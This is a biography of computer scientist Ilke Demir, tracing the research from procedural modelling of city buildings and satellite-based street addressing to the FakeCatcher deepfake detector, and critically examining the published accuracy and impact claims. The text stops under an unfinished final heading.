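# Ilke Demir: a professional biography

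## Who is Ilke Demir, and what did the doctorate at Purdue contribute?

Ilke Demir is a computer scientist who works on telling real media from fake. Demir's best-known project is FakeCatcher, a deepfake detector that looks for signs of a pulse in a filmed face. A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording that someone has made or altered with AI so that a person, or what the person does, is not real. Demir led deepfake research at Intel and is now founder and chief executive of Cauth AI, a company that builds AI platforms for media content, according to *Can You Still Trust the Eye in the Sky?*, a keynote page from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Demir began in research by studying buildings and how a computer could work out the rules behind a city's repeated shapes.

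### Education

Demir earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering, with a minor in electrical and electronics engineering, from Middle East Technical University in Turkey in 2010. According to the short biography at the end of Demir's 2015 conference abstract, *Proceduralization of Urban Models*, Demir began research in the university's KOVAN robotics lab, spent two and a half years as the department's student system administrator, and was a software intern at Havelsan, a Turkish defence software company. *Ilke Demir*, a contributor page from SIGGRAPH, the main computer graphics conference, describes the Havelsan work as graphics and simulation.

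Demir earned a master's degree and a doctorate in computer science at Purdue University in Indiana. Daniel Aliaga, who researches digital models of cities, advised the doctorate. Bedrich Benes, from Purdue's computer graphics technology department, co-wrote most of the papers. Aliaga's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a joint journal article with Demir as early as 2013, on reconstructing urban buildings in 3D.

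The doctorate most likely dates from 2017. The Eurographics digital library lists the dissertation, *A Generalized Proceduralization Framework for Urban Models with Applications in Procedural Modeling*, as published by ProQuest that year, and SIGGRAPH still described Demir as a PhD candidate in 2016. Purdue's own record of the dissertation shows no year, so Demir could also have received the degree in December 2016, with publication a few weeks later.

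ORNL's page lists a Bilsland Dissertation Fellowship among Demir's honours, a Purdue award for doctoral students who are finishing their dissertations. Aliaga's list of student-support funding includes six months of the fellowship in autumn 2016, for a project called "Inverse Procedural Modeling". The entry names no recipient, but the subject and date fit Demir. The list has three other Bilsland awards between 2009 and 2022. The fellowship is evidence that Purdue funded the end of Demir's doctorate, but weak evidence of how the finished work compared with others.

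### Procedural models and the missing structure

Most 3D models of buildings are long lists of polygons. A procedural model instead stores rules that generate the shape. For example, one rule might say that a facade consists of five floors, and another that a floor consists of eight windows. Changing the eight to ten gives every floor ten windows. These rules are the model's grammar. Its terminal symbols stand for pieces of geometry, such as a window, and its non-terminal symbols stand for larger parts that a rule breaks down further. Generation starts from a single symbol, the axiom, and applies rules until only terminals are left. Demir's grammars are context-free, so each rule replaces one symbol regardless of its neighbours.

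Such rules are compact and easy to change, but writing them is slow. Demir writes in the dissertation's abstract that the work also requires expert knowledge and gives artists little control over the result. Public databases hold many finished building models, made from scans or by human modellers. These look right but are hard to edit. Anyone who wants to change all the windows has to find them first, because nothing in the file marks a group of triangles as a window or links it to the identical window beside it.

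Demir proposed extracting the rules from the finished models automatically, a process Demir calls proceduralization. In *Guided proceduralization*, Demir and Aliaga (2018) express this as the inverse of ordinary procedural modelling. Procedural modelling is a function P that turns a grammar G into a model M, so P(G) = M. Proceduralization recovers the grammar from the model, so P⁻¹(M) = G.

Running it backwards does not give a single answer. A grammar whose only terminal is the entire city reproduces the city perfectly but is useless. No algorithm can find the shortest possible grammar in general, because the length of the shortest description of an object (its Kolmogorov complexity) is uncomputable. Every method in this line of work therefore uses heuristics to find a grammar that is short enough and has parts that a person would recognise.

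### From a city to a grammar

*Proceduralization of Buildings at City Scale* (Demir, Aliaga and Benes, 2014) describes the city version. The program accepts any collection of 3D buildings that a computer can render, and first cuts each building into horizontal slabs, called components. To find where to cut, it moves a plane up from the ground, renders the building's outline at each height and compares it with the previous one. It cuts where the rate of change jumps, such as where a tower rises from a wider base. An evenly sloping roof changes at a steady rate, so it stays in one piece.

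Each component then gets a feature vector, a list of eleven numbers. The program renders the component from four sides, finds the windows and averages their measurements. The first number is the count of corners in a simplified version of the outline. Four more are the average width and height of the windows and the average horizontal and vertical gaps between them. One is how much of each window's bounding rectangle is wall, and another is the brightness of the wall. The last four are the width, height, depth and rotation of the box around the component.

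With these numbers the program can sort components into types. The dissimilarity of components i and j is

d = ‖W(Fᵢ − Fⱼ)‖

where F is the feature vector and W a set of weights. More weight on window features suits views from the street, and more weight on size suits views from far off. The sorting itself uses k-means clustering, a standard way of dividing points into k groups around k averages. The program starts with k at half the number of components and keeps halving it until one type remains, and the user chooses a level. One component per type then stands in for all the others. At a fine level the city keeps its variety. At the coarsest it consists of copies of one average building.

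Next comes the search for types that recur together. For every pair of nearby types the program computes

D = (w₁μ + w₂σ) / r

where r counts how often the two types occur as neighbours, μ measures how far apart they stand, σ measures how much that distance varies, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. D is small for types that often stand close together at an even spacing. The program treats the types as nodes in a network, with these values on the links, and applies Girvan–Newman clustering, which finds communities in a network by removing the links that run between them. Each community becomes a new, larger part. The same procedure then runs on the larger parts, with a looser tolerance, until a single node is left for the whole city.

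That leaves a tree, and each branching point gives one rule. Each symbol in a rule has a matrix containing the part's position, rotation and size relative to its parent, averaged over all the places where the part occurs.

A toy example shows the whole path. Take a street of six buildings, ABABAB, where each building is a single component. The clustering finds two types, A and B. Since an A and a B keep turning up side by side at the same distance, the network step joins them into a new part, P. The grammar is then

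S → P P P
P → A B

and the file holds two shapes and two rules in place of six shapes. Swapping B for another building changes three plots at once. Rewriting the first rule as S → P P P P P makes the street longer. The price is that the three B buildings have to share one shape, so if one of them had an odd balcony, the balcony may be gone.

Demir and colleagues ran the program on models of parts of New York, Chicago and San Francisco, each with 10,000 to 19,000 components. It made the geometry and textures 2 to 21 times smaller. The grammars had between 177 and a few thousand terminals and from 5 to about 100 non-terminals. Preprocessing took 2 to 4 hours for a city of 3,000 to 6,000 buildings, and later edits took seconds. Representing each type by the member with the fewest polygons, instead of the most typical member, cut the polygon count about tenfold at roughly the same error.

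The compression figures depend on how much variety the user is willing to lose. They also rely on the method's own measure of error, the spread of feature vectors within each type, and two facades can differ in ways that eleven numbers don't capture. The applications of the grammars are more interesting. The program filled the outline of the letters "3DV" (the name of the conference) with new city blocks in the style of New York. In another demonstration, it searched the New York grammar for places where the window patterns from a few street-level photographs stand next to each other, and narrowed the photographer's position to four candidates. A person first had to straighten the photographs by hand.

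### What the later papers added

Horizontal slabs work for a skyline but are too crude for a single building, which has doors, columns and ornaments. Software at the time usually cut a model into parts first and then looked for similar ones. In their SIGGRAPH paper *Coupled Segmentation and Similarity Detection for Architectural Models*, Demir, Aliaga and Benes (2015) did both at once. They treated the building as a set of triangles and covered each triangle exactly once, using connected pieces that repeat as often as possible. Each copy of a piece that occurs n times carries a penalty of 1/n², so the method favors repetition.

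They illustrate this with the string ABCABABCAB. The program starts from every A and tries to grow all the copies in step. Every A is followed by a B, so AB becomes a piece. Only some of the ABs are followed by a C, so growth stops there, and the leftover Cs form a second type. The answer is AB four times and C twice. Taken literally, the cost formula would select ABCAB twice, which scores 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, lower than the 4 × 1/16 + 2 × 1/4 = 0.75 for the program's answer. So the growing procedure, more than the formula, determines what counts as a part.

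On 50 buildings, the method took about 4 minutes on average and 21 at most. There is no single correct way to divide a building, so Demir and colleagues compared the output with divisions by students who had 3D modelling experience. The students needed 22 to 132 minutes per model. The method divided the buildings at least as finely as the students did, and on one complex building it found six times as many repeating components. It did badly on shapes without clear repetition, such as a human hand.

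A laser scan of a building consists of millions of loose points, with gaps wherever something blocked the scanner's view. Demir, Aliaga and Benes used repetition to fill these gaps in *Procedural Editing of 3D Building Point Clouds*, presented the same year at ICCV, a computer vision conference. A user marks regions with a few mouse strokes, and the program finds repeated parts. It lays all the copies of a window over one another, merges them into one fuller window, and replaces each copy with the result. In one building, 93% of the components ended up with 1.2 to 4 times their original number of points. The number of points is only an indirect sign of accuracy, because a window that differed from its neighbours would come out looking like them.

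In 2016, Demir, Aliaga and Benes turned their attention to the person editing the model, in a paper for the 3DV conference. *Proceduralization for Editing 3D Architectural Models* describes a grammar whose basic operation splits a box into eight smaller boxes at a chosen point. To find a regular pattern, the program measures the distances between all copies of a part and looks for the smallest one that divides the rest. Six windows at horizontal distances of 5 and 10 and a vertical distance of 3 thus become one rule, "subdivide 3 by 2", which the user never has to see. When the user stretches a facade on screen, the program solves for new positions that keep neighbouring parts attached and produces a new building in less than a second.

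All these systems still produced one grammar per model, and it might not be the one an artist wanted. For example, a double window could count as one part or two. In their 2018 article on guided proceduralization, Demir and Aliaga let the user decide. The user specifies roughly what the grammar should look like, such as how many kinds of part it has and how often patterns repeat, and an optimiser adjusts the program's internal settings until the grammar comes close. Because the best grammar cannot be computed, the method uses a target set by a person. For a New York model of about 4,000 buildings, the system reduced 1.7 million polygons to 175,000 and 1,060 MB of textures to 49 MB. Demir and Aliaga give the compression as 95%, which matches the textures, but the polygon reduction is closer to 90%.

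The same article compares guided proceduralization with an older system by Demir and colleagues. Moving each vertex by up to 0.1% of the building's diagonal disrupted the older system's labels. At 1%, the older system failed completely, but guided proceduralization still found a grammar of the requested form. The SIGGRAPH paper had reported stable components up to 2%. Different test buildings may explain the difference, but the lower figure is safer to assume for a messy model.

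### Did the dissertation found a field?

MIT Technology Review's *Ilke Demir*, a speaker biography, describes the dissertation as work that "pioneered the area of proceduralization". A biography on TechCamp, a US government site, has nearly the same sentence, so the two probably draw on one text and count as a single source. ORNL makes the stronger claim that the doctoral work "pioneered generative model research over a decade before it became mainstream".

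Demir's own papers suggest a more modest contribution. Researchers, some of them at Purdue, were already deriving rules from existing shapes, a field called inverse procedural modelling. Aliaga lists a 2007 article on style grammars for architecture and a 2010 article, with Benes and three others, on inverse procedural modelling by automatically generating L-systems, a type of grammar first used by biologists for plants. Also in 2010, Bokeloh, Wand and Seidel used partial symmetries to take buildings apart and assemble new ones, while Toshev, Mordohai and Taskar parsed scanned buildings into hierarchies of parts; Demir and co-authors cite both papers. In 2012, Vanegas and colleagues, including Aliaga and Benes, worked at the scale of whole cities.

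The 2014 paper claims only to be the first, to its authors' knowledge, to achieve automatic proceduralization "at city scale". Demir and Aliaga credit Demir and colleagues in their text with introducing proceduralization, but their chart of the field puts the 2010 papers by Bokeloh and Toshev ahead of Demir's in the proceduralization row.

Demir's programs differed from their predecessors by starting from bare geometry and producing an editable grammar, for city models, single buildings and scans alike. Vanegas and colleagues needed a procedural model as input. Bokeloh's method could build new models but, in Demir and Aliaga's reading, did not formally yield a procedural one, and Toshev's gave no grammar that a user could edit. The dissertation therefore substantially extended the existing field of inverse procedural modelling, under a name that Demir promoted.

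ORNL's version is harder to defend. The dates are a problem, since the first of these papers appeared in 2014 and AI image generators reached a wide public in 2022. "Generative model" now also usually means a neural network that learns from a very large number of examples. The 2014 program generated new city blocks, but it got its rules by clustering the buildings of one city at a time and did not train a neural network.

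## What did Demir do between the doctorate and deepfake research at Intel?

Demir interned at Pixar during the doctorate, then worked at Facebook, a startup and Intel's 3D film studio. The best-documented project from these years is a system that creates street addresses from satellite images, and Demir's biographies make large claims about it.

### Pixar

Demir was an intern at Pixar Animation Studios in 2015–2016, according to SIGGRAPH. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's speaker biography, *Dr. Ilke Demir*, credits Demir with technical contributions to *Finding Dory* (2016), *Coco* (2017) and *Toy Story 4* (2019), but doesn't describe them. Since the last two films came out after the internship, Demir's contribution to them was probably software that Pixar kept using, or early production work.

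### Street addresses from satellite images

After the doctorate, Demir became a postdoctoral researcher at Facebook and worked with Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab. The team presented a first version of its addressing system in a July 2017 workshop paper, *Robocodes* (Demir, Hughes and colleagues, 2017), and gave the full account in a journal article, *Generative Street Addresses from Satellite Imagery* (Demir, Hughes and colleagues, 2018).

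In a neighbourhood without street names, people find a house by landmarks and by asking around. Companies had already offered digital substitutes. One, what3words, labels any spot on Earth with three random words, such as parrot.failed.casino for a place near the Indian city of Dhule. The words don't show which street the place is on or what lies next to it. Demir and colleagues wanted computer-generated addresses that worked like ordinary ones, with house numbers that rise along the street. Their address for the same spot is 715D.NE127.Dhule.MhIn.

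The program begins by finding roads. Mapping specialists labelled each pixel of sample satellite images as road or not road, and the team used these labels to train a modified version of a neural network called SegNet. Each pixel covers about half a metre of ground. Of the pixels the network marked as road, 72.6% were road, but it found only 57.2% of all road pixels. Another network, DeepLab, reached 75.4% and 75.9% on the same two measures. The team stayed with SegNet because DeepLab showed signs of overfitting, or starting to memorise its training images.

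The network's roads have gaps, so the program joins loose ends that point in nearly the same direction. It then cuts the roads into segments at intersections and merges in any roads already in OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers.

Next it divides the city into regions. It treats intersections as the nodes of a network and cuts the network where few roads connect the two sides, such as at a river or a mountain pass. The team also tried Girvan–Newman clustering, which Demir had used on city models at Purdue. Experts judged that both methods gave realistic neighbourhoods, and the team chose normalised min-cut because it was faster. The team aimed for about 89 roads per region to keep road numbers to two digits, but the Dhule address has a road 127.

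The program then labels the region with the densest roads CA and treats it as the city centre. Every other region gets a letter for its direction from the centre (N, S, W or E) and a second letter that advances with distance. Roads that run roughly north–south get odd numbers, and roads that run east–west get even ones. The program places a marker every 5 metres along each road, with even numbers on the right and odd on the left. A final letter gives the distance from the road, also in steps of 5 metres.

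The address 38K WB14, for example, is a house in the second region west of the centre, on road 14, which runs east–west. The house is 38 × 5 = 190 metres along the road and, since K is the eleventh letter, 11 × 5 = 55 metres away from it. A newcomer could misread some labels, such as NE127, a road whose "NE" means the fifth region to the north, not north-east.

The letters of the alphabet cover distances up to 130 metres from the road. Beyond that, the program uses a code made from latitude and longitude, so even a ship in the Atlantic can have an address. Each address ends with the year of its version. If someone builds a road between WK15 and WK17, the new road is called WK15a until the next yearly update.

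Demir and colleagues describe the whole procedure as similar to inverse procedural modelling, since it cuts a scene into parts and then labels them. This links the work to her doctorate, but according to the article's statement of contributions, the central idea came from Raskar, who led the team. Aman Raj and Forest Hughes ran the machine-learning experiments on roads and regions. Demir designed the evaluation, did the theoretical analysis and wrote the article. In line with that statement, TechCamp credits the team with the invention, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory credits Demir alone.

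### How well did the addresses work?

The team processed more than ten cities, covering over 16,000 square kilometres, and published the code. In one unmapped suburb, the system recovered 90.51% of the roads, and the average per city was close to 80%. These figures are much higher than the 57.2% for road pixels, probably because they include the repair of broken roads and because the city average measures how much people had to correct by hand. In three cities in developing countries, the system gave addresses to more than 80% of the populated area.

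To test whether the new addresses made places easier to find, the team organised a kind of treasure hunt. Several local people with little formal education looked for places using the existing descriptions, while GPS devices recorded their routes. They also searched with the new addresses, after a short tutorial and with a printed map. Travel times were 21.7% lower with the new addresses, or 52.4 seconds on average, which implies that a typical trip with the existing descriptions took about four minutes.

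The introduction to the same article gives the reduction as 60%. That sentence also appears in the 2017 paper, so the team may have failed to update it. *Addressing the Invisible*, a later summary by Demir and Raskar (2018), repeats the 21.7%, which is the figure to use. Even that reduction is hard to attribute to the addresses, because people had a map and a tutorial only with the new system and may have walked some of the routes before. A fairer test would have given both groups a map.

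### Four billion people

Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes the addresses as "helping four billion people lacking proper addressing systems". The number goes back to the 2017 paper, in which Demir and colleagues write that 75% of the world lacks street addresses and that, according to the United Nations, this makes four billion people "invisible". They cite no UN document. Their source for the 75% is a 2015 magazine article, which they also cite for what3words, a company that stands to benefit if the problem looks large.

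The meaning of the 75% figure also changes. In the 2017 paper it is the share of the world without street addresses and, a few lines later, the share of roads that are unmapped. In the 2018 article it is the share of roads without adequate addressing. None of these is a share of people. Three quarters of the world's population at the time would have been well over five billion, but the abstract of another 2018 paper, by Demir, Hughes and colleagues, *A Holistic Framework for Addressing the World using Machine Learning*, mentions only "millions" of people cut off from basic services.

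Many people lack a usable address, but four billion is an estimate of how many might need such a system, not how many have used it. Demir and colleagues mention the figure as their motivation in the journal article. The satellite tiles for their three example cities in developing countries cover about 173,000 people in total. They had deployed the system "in small use cases" and hoped that cities or states would adopt it. The headline of a 2018 MIT Technology Review article, which Women's Media Center includes in its press list, is worded more carefully than the biography: "Billions of people lack an address. Machine learning could change that."

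### Did the work win the Jack Dangermond Award?

The street-address article won a yearly prize in the Jack Dangermond Award, which the International Society for Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing (ISPRS) gives for papers in its geo-information journal. A jury picks a best paper for each year and, at the end of a period of several years, chooses an overall winner from among them. ISPRS's *The Jack Dangermond Award* lists the article, with all eight authors, as "Best Paper 2018". The overall award for 2017–2019 went to Florent Poux and Roland Billen for a 2019 paper on 3D point clouds.

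The overall winner receives 10,000 dollars. The best papers of the other years receive a certificate and a journal subscription, according to ISPRS's *Jack Dangermond Best Paper Award 2019*. Demir's biographies say only that Demir received the Jack Dangermond Award. ISPRS also uses that name for the yearly prizes, so the statement is defensible, but "best paper of 2018" would be clearer.

### DeepGlobe 2018

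Computer vision researchers had large public collections of everyday photographs for comparing their methods, but paid less attention to satellite images. Demir and colleagues at Facebook, the satellite company DigitalGlobe and other institutions set up a competition to change that, described in *DeepGlobe 2018* (Demir, Koperski and colleagues, 2018). Two of the competition's three tasks, finding roads and classifying land, match problems that the address system had to solve.

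| Task | Data | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Find the roads | 8,570 images | Thailand, Indonesia, India |
| Outline each building | 24,586 scenes with 302,701 buildings | Las Vegas, Paris, Shanghai, Khartoum |
| Classify the land as urban, farmland, rangeland, forest, water or barren | 1,146 images | Mainly rural areas |

The organisers hoped better road maps would help rescuers after disasters, and building and land data would help with population estimates, farming and planning. By mid-May 2018, a month before the closing workshop at the CVPR conference, more than 950 participants had registered and the leaderboards showed more than 90 valid entries.

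Roads make up less than 5% of the pixels in the road images, so a program could get 95% of them right by finding no roads at all. The organisers therefore scored the overlap between the predicted and the true roads:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Here TP counts the road pixels the program found, FP the pixels it wrongly marked as road, and FN the road pixels it missed. If an image has 100 road pixels and a program finds 80 of them and wrongly marks 20 others, it scores 80 / 120, or about 0.67.

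This measure has a weakness, given the uses the organisers had in mind. If a tree hides a few metres of road and a program leaves a gap there, the program loses only a handful of pixels, but the gap cuts the street in two for anyone planning a route. An earlier competition, SpaceNet, had used a score that penalises such breaks.

SpaceNet also supplied the building data. Its organisers write in *SpaceNet* (2018) that they assisted with DeepGlobe and that much of the DeepGlobe data came from their collection. SpaceNet supplied over 70% of the images but only about a fifth of the area covered, because each of its scenes is small. Demir and colleagues describe the land-cover collection as the first public one to show mainly rural areas in satellite images sharper than a metre per pixel.

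### Virtual reality and a startup

Demir also used deep learning to study how people behave in virtual reality. In TechChannel's interview *A Deep Dive Into Deep Fakes With Dr. Ilke Demir*, Demir says that this research involved gaze and gestures, and that it was under way when deepfakes first appeared and the idea for FakeCatcher took shape. There is little public record of the research. As of July 2024, dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, listed no paper by Demir on it from the Facebook years.

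TechCamp says that before joining Intel, Demir was a visiting scholar at UCLA and had "a brief startup experience (with a successful acquisition)". The startup was almost certainly DeepScale. Computer Vision News (2019) called Demir a research scientist there in its April issue, and *SkelNetOn 2019*, a paper by Demir, Hahn and colleagues from the same year, also gives DeepScale as Demir's affiliation.

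DeepScale made computer vision software that could run on the low-power processors in ordinary cars, according to Siebel School's *Tesla is Buying Computer Vision Start-up DeepScale* (2019). Tesla bought the company because it wanted to develop driverless cars. Reisinger (2019), in *Why Tesla Quietly Acquired DeepScale*, reported the purchase on 2 October 2019. Demir was last known to be affiliated with Facebook in November 2018, so the stay at DeepScale was short. It is unclear whether Demir was still there when Tesla bought it.

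SkelNetOn was another competition, though it had little to do with cars. It grew out of a research network for women who work on shape modelling. Participants wrote programs to reduce a shape to its skeleton, a set of thin lines through the middle. Each point on the skeleton is the centre of a circle that just fits inside the shape. The skeleton of a hand has a line along each finger. With existing methods, a tiny bump on the outline could produce a long extra branch. Demir and colleagues wanted to see whether neural networks could learn to ignore the bumps. They provided 1,725 shapes in 90 categories and set separate tasks for skeletons made of pixels, points and smooth curves. By mid-April 2019, more than 200 participants had registered and 37 valid entries had come in, a smaller response than DeepGlobe's.

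### Intel Studios

Demir's first known role at Intel was at Intel Studios, which made films by volumetric capture. Cameras around a stage record a performance from every side at once, and software combines the recordings into a moving 3D model. A viewer with a headset can walk around the performer. A Women's Media Center biography, whose newest press item dates from October 2020, describes Demir as a senior research scientist leading research at "the world's largest volumetric capture stage".

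According to SIGGRAPH's 2021 biography, the research was meant to bridge "the gap between the creative process and AI approaches". dblp lists no paper by Demir about volumetric capture, so outsiders can't judge how far the research got. The studio has since closed, but the biographies give no date or reason.

Demir gave TechChannel an example of the work. The studio was shooting an augmented-reality series when Covid kept the presenter from coming in for an episode. The team asked the presenter to perform the script at home in front of an ordinary camera, then transferred the performance to a 3D capture of the presenter from an earlier visit. Demir calls the result a "3D deep fake" and considers it a good use of the technology because the presenter had agreed to it.

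## How does FakeCatcher detect a deepfake, and how well does it work?

FakeCatcher measures the small colour changes that a pulse causes in the skin and checks whether they are consistent across the face. It did well on the test collections of its time, but it labels many real videos as fake. Later research casts doubt on whether detectors of this kind measure a pulse.

### Where the idea came from

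During the virtual-reality research, Demir reasoned that people on video must have some sign of authenticity a detector could rely on, according to the TechChannel interview. Demir knew of MIT work on reading the pulse from ordinary video and brought in Umur Ciftci of Binghamton University, an expert on such signals.

*FakeCatcher* (Ciftci and Demir, 2019) first appeared as a preprint in January 2019. It lists Demir at Facebook, so the idea predates Demir's job at Intel. By the 2020 version, Demir was at Intel Studios and Lijun Yin had joined as third author. Yin is a computer science professor at Binghamton and directs the laboratory where Ciftci was a doctoral student.

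Before FakeCatcher, Conotter, Bodnari and colleagues used the pulse to tell computer-generated faces from human ones in *Physiologically-based detection of computer generated faces in video* (2014). Ciftci, Demir and Yin claim only that, to their knowledge, they were the first to study generative models through biological signals. In *PulseGuard* (2026), Harraq and Aldwairi also credit FakeCatcher with pioneering the approach for deepfakes.

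### Reading a pulse from a video

The technique is called photoplethysmography, or PPG. Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so skin reflects slightly less light each time a heartbeat pushes more blood through it. People can't see the difference, but a program can detect it by averaging the colour of a patch of skin in each video frame. If the heart beats 72 times a minute and the camera records 30 frames a second, the average colour should rise and fall once every 25 frames.

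Head movement, changing light and video compression also alter the skin's colour on video, often by more than the pulse does. FakeCatcher therefore relies on agreement between different parts of the face. The same heart pumps blood to the whole face, so the colour of both cheeks should change in the same rhythm. Developers usually train deepfake generators to produce convincing pictures, which don't require this agreement.

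### From skin colour to a verdict

FakeCatcher cuts a video into segments, usually of 128 frames, which last a little over four seconds, or about five heartbeats. The first version of the method computes two signals each for the left cheek, the right cheek and the middle of the face. One signal uses only the green channel of the image and is less affected by compression, while the other combines the colour channels and is less affected by changing light.

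Ciftci and Demir began with an easier problem than detection, which was to identify the real video in a pair made up of a real video and a fake version of it. They computed each signal's power spectrum, which shows how much the signal varies at each frequency. A pulse of 72 beats a minute, for example, adds power at 1.2 hertz (cycles per second). They then compared the spectra of different regions. In 99.39% of the pairs in a test sample, the spectra agreed more closely in the real video. This result is of little use to someone who has a suspicious video but no original to compare it with.

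To classify single videos, the researchers summarised the signals in 126 numbers and trained a support vector machine, a standard program that learns a boundary between two classes. It classified 75% of segments correctly. When they averaged the probabilities from all the segments in a video, they classified 82.55% of videos correctly. For example, if three segments have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 of being fake, the average is 0.7 and the video counts as fake, although one segment looked real.

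Most of the errors were real segments that the program misclassified as fake, often because the camera moved or the light was uneven. These problems tend to affect only part of the face, so the 2020 version uses more regions. It divides the middle of the face into 32 patches and turns their signals into an image called a PPG map, with one row for each patch and one column for each frame. In an ideal recording of a real face, a pulse of 72 beats a minute would appear as about five vertical stripes across the map. Another 32 rows hold the power spectra of the patches.

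A small neural network then sorts the maps into real and fake. On a collection called Face Forensics, it classified 90.66% of videos correctly without the spectra and 96% with them. The maps clearly improved accuracy on videos the researchers had collected online, where the same kind of network got 54.56% right when trained on pictures of faces, but 87.62% of segments right when trained on PPG maps. In their comparison with other detectors, FakeCatcher got 91.07% of videos right, and the best rival got 82.22%.

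### What the accuracy figures mean

The 2020 version reports these results:

| Collection | All videos correct | Real videos correct | Fakes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| UADFV (a small collection) | 97.36% | 94.93% | 100% |
| Face Forensics | 96% | 94.24% | 97.75% |
| FaceForensics++ | 94.65% | 88.25% | 96.25% |
| Celeb-DF | 91.50% | 76.40% | 99.41% |
| The authors' own collection | 91.07% | 85.26% | 96.89% |

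The 96% accuracy that Intel later advertised is the best of the four main results. It comes from Face Forensics, where one program, Face2Face, made all the fakes. Demir told TechChannel that the results on other collections, including Celeb-DF (91.50%) and FaceForensics++ (94.65%), were in the "high 90s", which overstates both figures.

The paper's own collection is closer to what a newsroom would face, because its videos came from many sources and unknown generators. But it is small, with 142 videos totaling 32 minutes. Training used 60% of them, which left fewer than 60 for testing, so one more error lowers the score by almost two percentage points.

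FakeCatcher was much better at detecting fakes than at recognizing real videos. On Celeb-DF, it labeled nearly a quarter of the real videos as fake. The overall score obscures this because about two thirds of the test videos were fake, as the three percentages imply. Blur lowered accuracy on Celeb-DF to 65.44% at the strongest setting, roughly what a program would score by calling every video fake.

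Ciftci, Demir and Yin also trained the detector on one collection and tested it on another. After training on Face Forensics, it classified only 67.61% of their own collection correctly. Training on FaceForensics++, which has fakes from four generators, raised this to 84.51%. Guessing would get about 50%, because that collection has about as many real videos as fakes.

The scores of 80.60% and 83.10% on FaceForensics++, and of 85.13% and 86.48% on Celeb-DF, are weaker evidence. FaceForensics++ has four fakes for every real video, and Celeb-DF has 6.34. If the tests used the whole collections, a program that labeled every video fake would have scored 80% on FaceForensics++ and 86.4% on Celeb-DF.

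In another test, they left each of the four generators in FaceForensics++ out of the training in turn and tested the detector on fakes from the omitted generator. Accuracy was between 93.75% and 96.25% for three of the generators but 81.25% for NeuralTextures. They conclude that FakeCatcher works independently of the generator and of video quality. Their results support the weaker claim that it often works on unfamiliar generators and needs a fairly clear picture.

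### Intel's real-time version

Intel announced a product version in November 2022 and called it "the world's first real-time deepfake detector that returns results in milliseconds". It runs on a server with a web interface, and one system with Intel's Xeon processors can handle up to 72 video streams at once. Intel contrasts this with detection apps that take hours but doesn't compare it with any named rival, so the only support for "world's first" is Intel's own statement. If the product uses segments as long as those in the paper, it needs about four seconds of video before it can start on a map, so the milliseconds can only refer to computing time.

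The announcement gives the accuracy as 96% without saying that this figure comes from one collection. Its wording also changed within days. An apparently earlier version, on Intel's Chinese newsroom site, describes Intel as "developing" FakeCatcher. The corrected version says that Intel "productized" it and that Demir designed it in collaboration with Ciftci. An editor's note dated 15 November says the update was meant to describe the collaboration better.

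Intel let the BBC try the system in July 2023. According to the BBC's *Intel's deepfake detector tested on real and fake videos*, reporters used about a dozen clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden, some real and some faked at MIT. In most of the fakes, only the mouth and voice had changed. The system caught every fake but one, but it also labeled several real videos as fake. The BBC noted that blood flow is harder to detect in pixelated video and that the system doesn't analyze sound, which would have helped with some of the real clips. By then the system also examined eye movements, so the BBC was not testing the pulse method alone.

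Demir replied that a firm verdict of "fake" carries a different weight from a warning that a video may be fake. By her account, the system is designed to be cautious. Ciftci, Demir and Yin had made the same argument in 2020, writing that false alarms were preferable to missed fakes in monitoring systems, as long as people could keep up with the manual checks.

That condition is hard to meet on a large platform. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 uploaded videos are fake, and that FakeCatcher performs as it did on its developers' own collection. It would catch 97 of the fakes but also flag about 1,460 real videos, so only about one in 16 flagged videos would be fake. The system is better suited to a journalist who already has reason to doubt a clip than to a social media company screening every upload, although Intel suggested both uses.

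A dozen clips are too few to estimate an error rate, but the BBC's result matches the pattern in the paper's figures. Matt Groh, a deepfake researcher at Northwestern University, told the BBC that he did not doubt Intel's statistics but questioned whether they were relevant to real-world conditions. Groh and other researchers wanted an independent evaluation.

### Can a deepfake have a heartbeat?

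Some deepfakes now give out signals of blood flow, although Demir told the BBC that faces created by deepfakes don't. Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues filmed twelve people in a studio for *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025) and recorded the pulse of some of them with medical sensors. They then made 858 face swaps with one method and 32 with DeepFaceLive, a free program. A face swap puts a new face on a real recording, called the driver video, and keeps the movements of the person in it.

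The team aligned the face from frame to frame, averaged its colour, subtracted noise that also appeared in the background and looked for a rhythm in the range of a human pulse. Their estimates for the real videos were off by 1.80 beats a minute on average. The fakes had kept the pulse of the person in the driver video, and the team's estimates of it were off by 1.85 and 3.24 beats a minute.

The fakes copied the heart rate in their driver videos imperfectly. The median correlation between the two was 0.55 for the main method and 0.89 for DeepFaceLive, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the institute where the team works, overstated the agreement when it announced that the patterns "matched exactly". In a set of older public fakes, the correlation ranged from −0.23 to 0.91. The weaker pulse in older fakes may help explain why pulse-based detectors looked promising in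 2020.

Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026), in *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, found that face swaps inherit part of the pulse from real footage, while videos that animate a person with someone else's movements lose most of it. They started with videos of 81 people and sensor readings of their pulse. The heart rate they recovered was off by 3.13 beats a minute in the real videos, 5.70 in the face swaps and 12.51 in the animated videos.

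A deepfake could have a plausible heart rate while the signals from different parts of the face disagree. FakeCatcher may still catch such a fake because it checks whether those signals fit together, rather than whether the face has a pulse. Seibold and colleagues themselves recommend looking at local blood flow. They trained a neural network on maps of local blood flow and reached an AUC of 0.874 in a preliminary experiment. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random real video, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

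They did not run FakeCatcher on the new fakes, however. A swap that copies the driver's pulse might also copy some of its pattern across the face, which would weaken FakeCatcher's defence. The face swaps of 2025 acquired a pulse without being trained to, whereas Ciftci, Demir and Yin had expected the threat to come from a generator deliberately trained to imitate biological signals. They wrote that such a generator would put "an expiration date on this work" but would be difficult to build.

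### Does the detector need a pulse?

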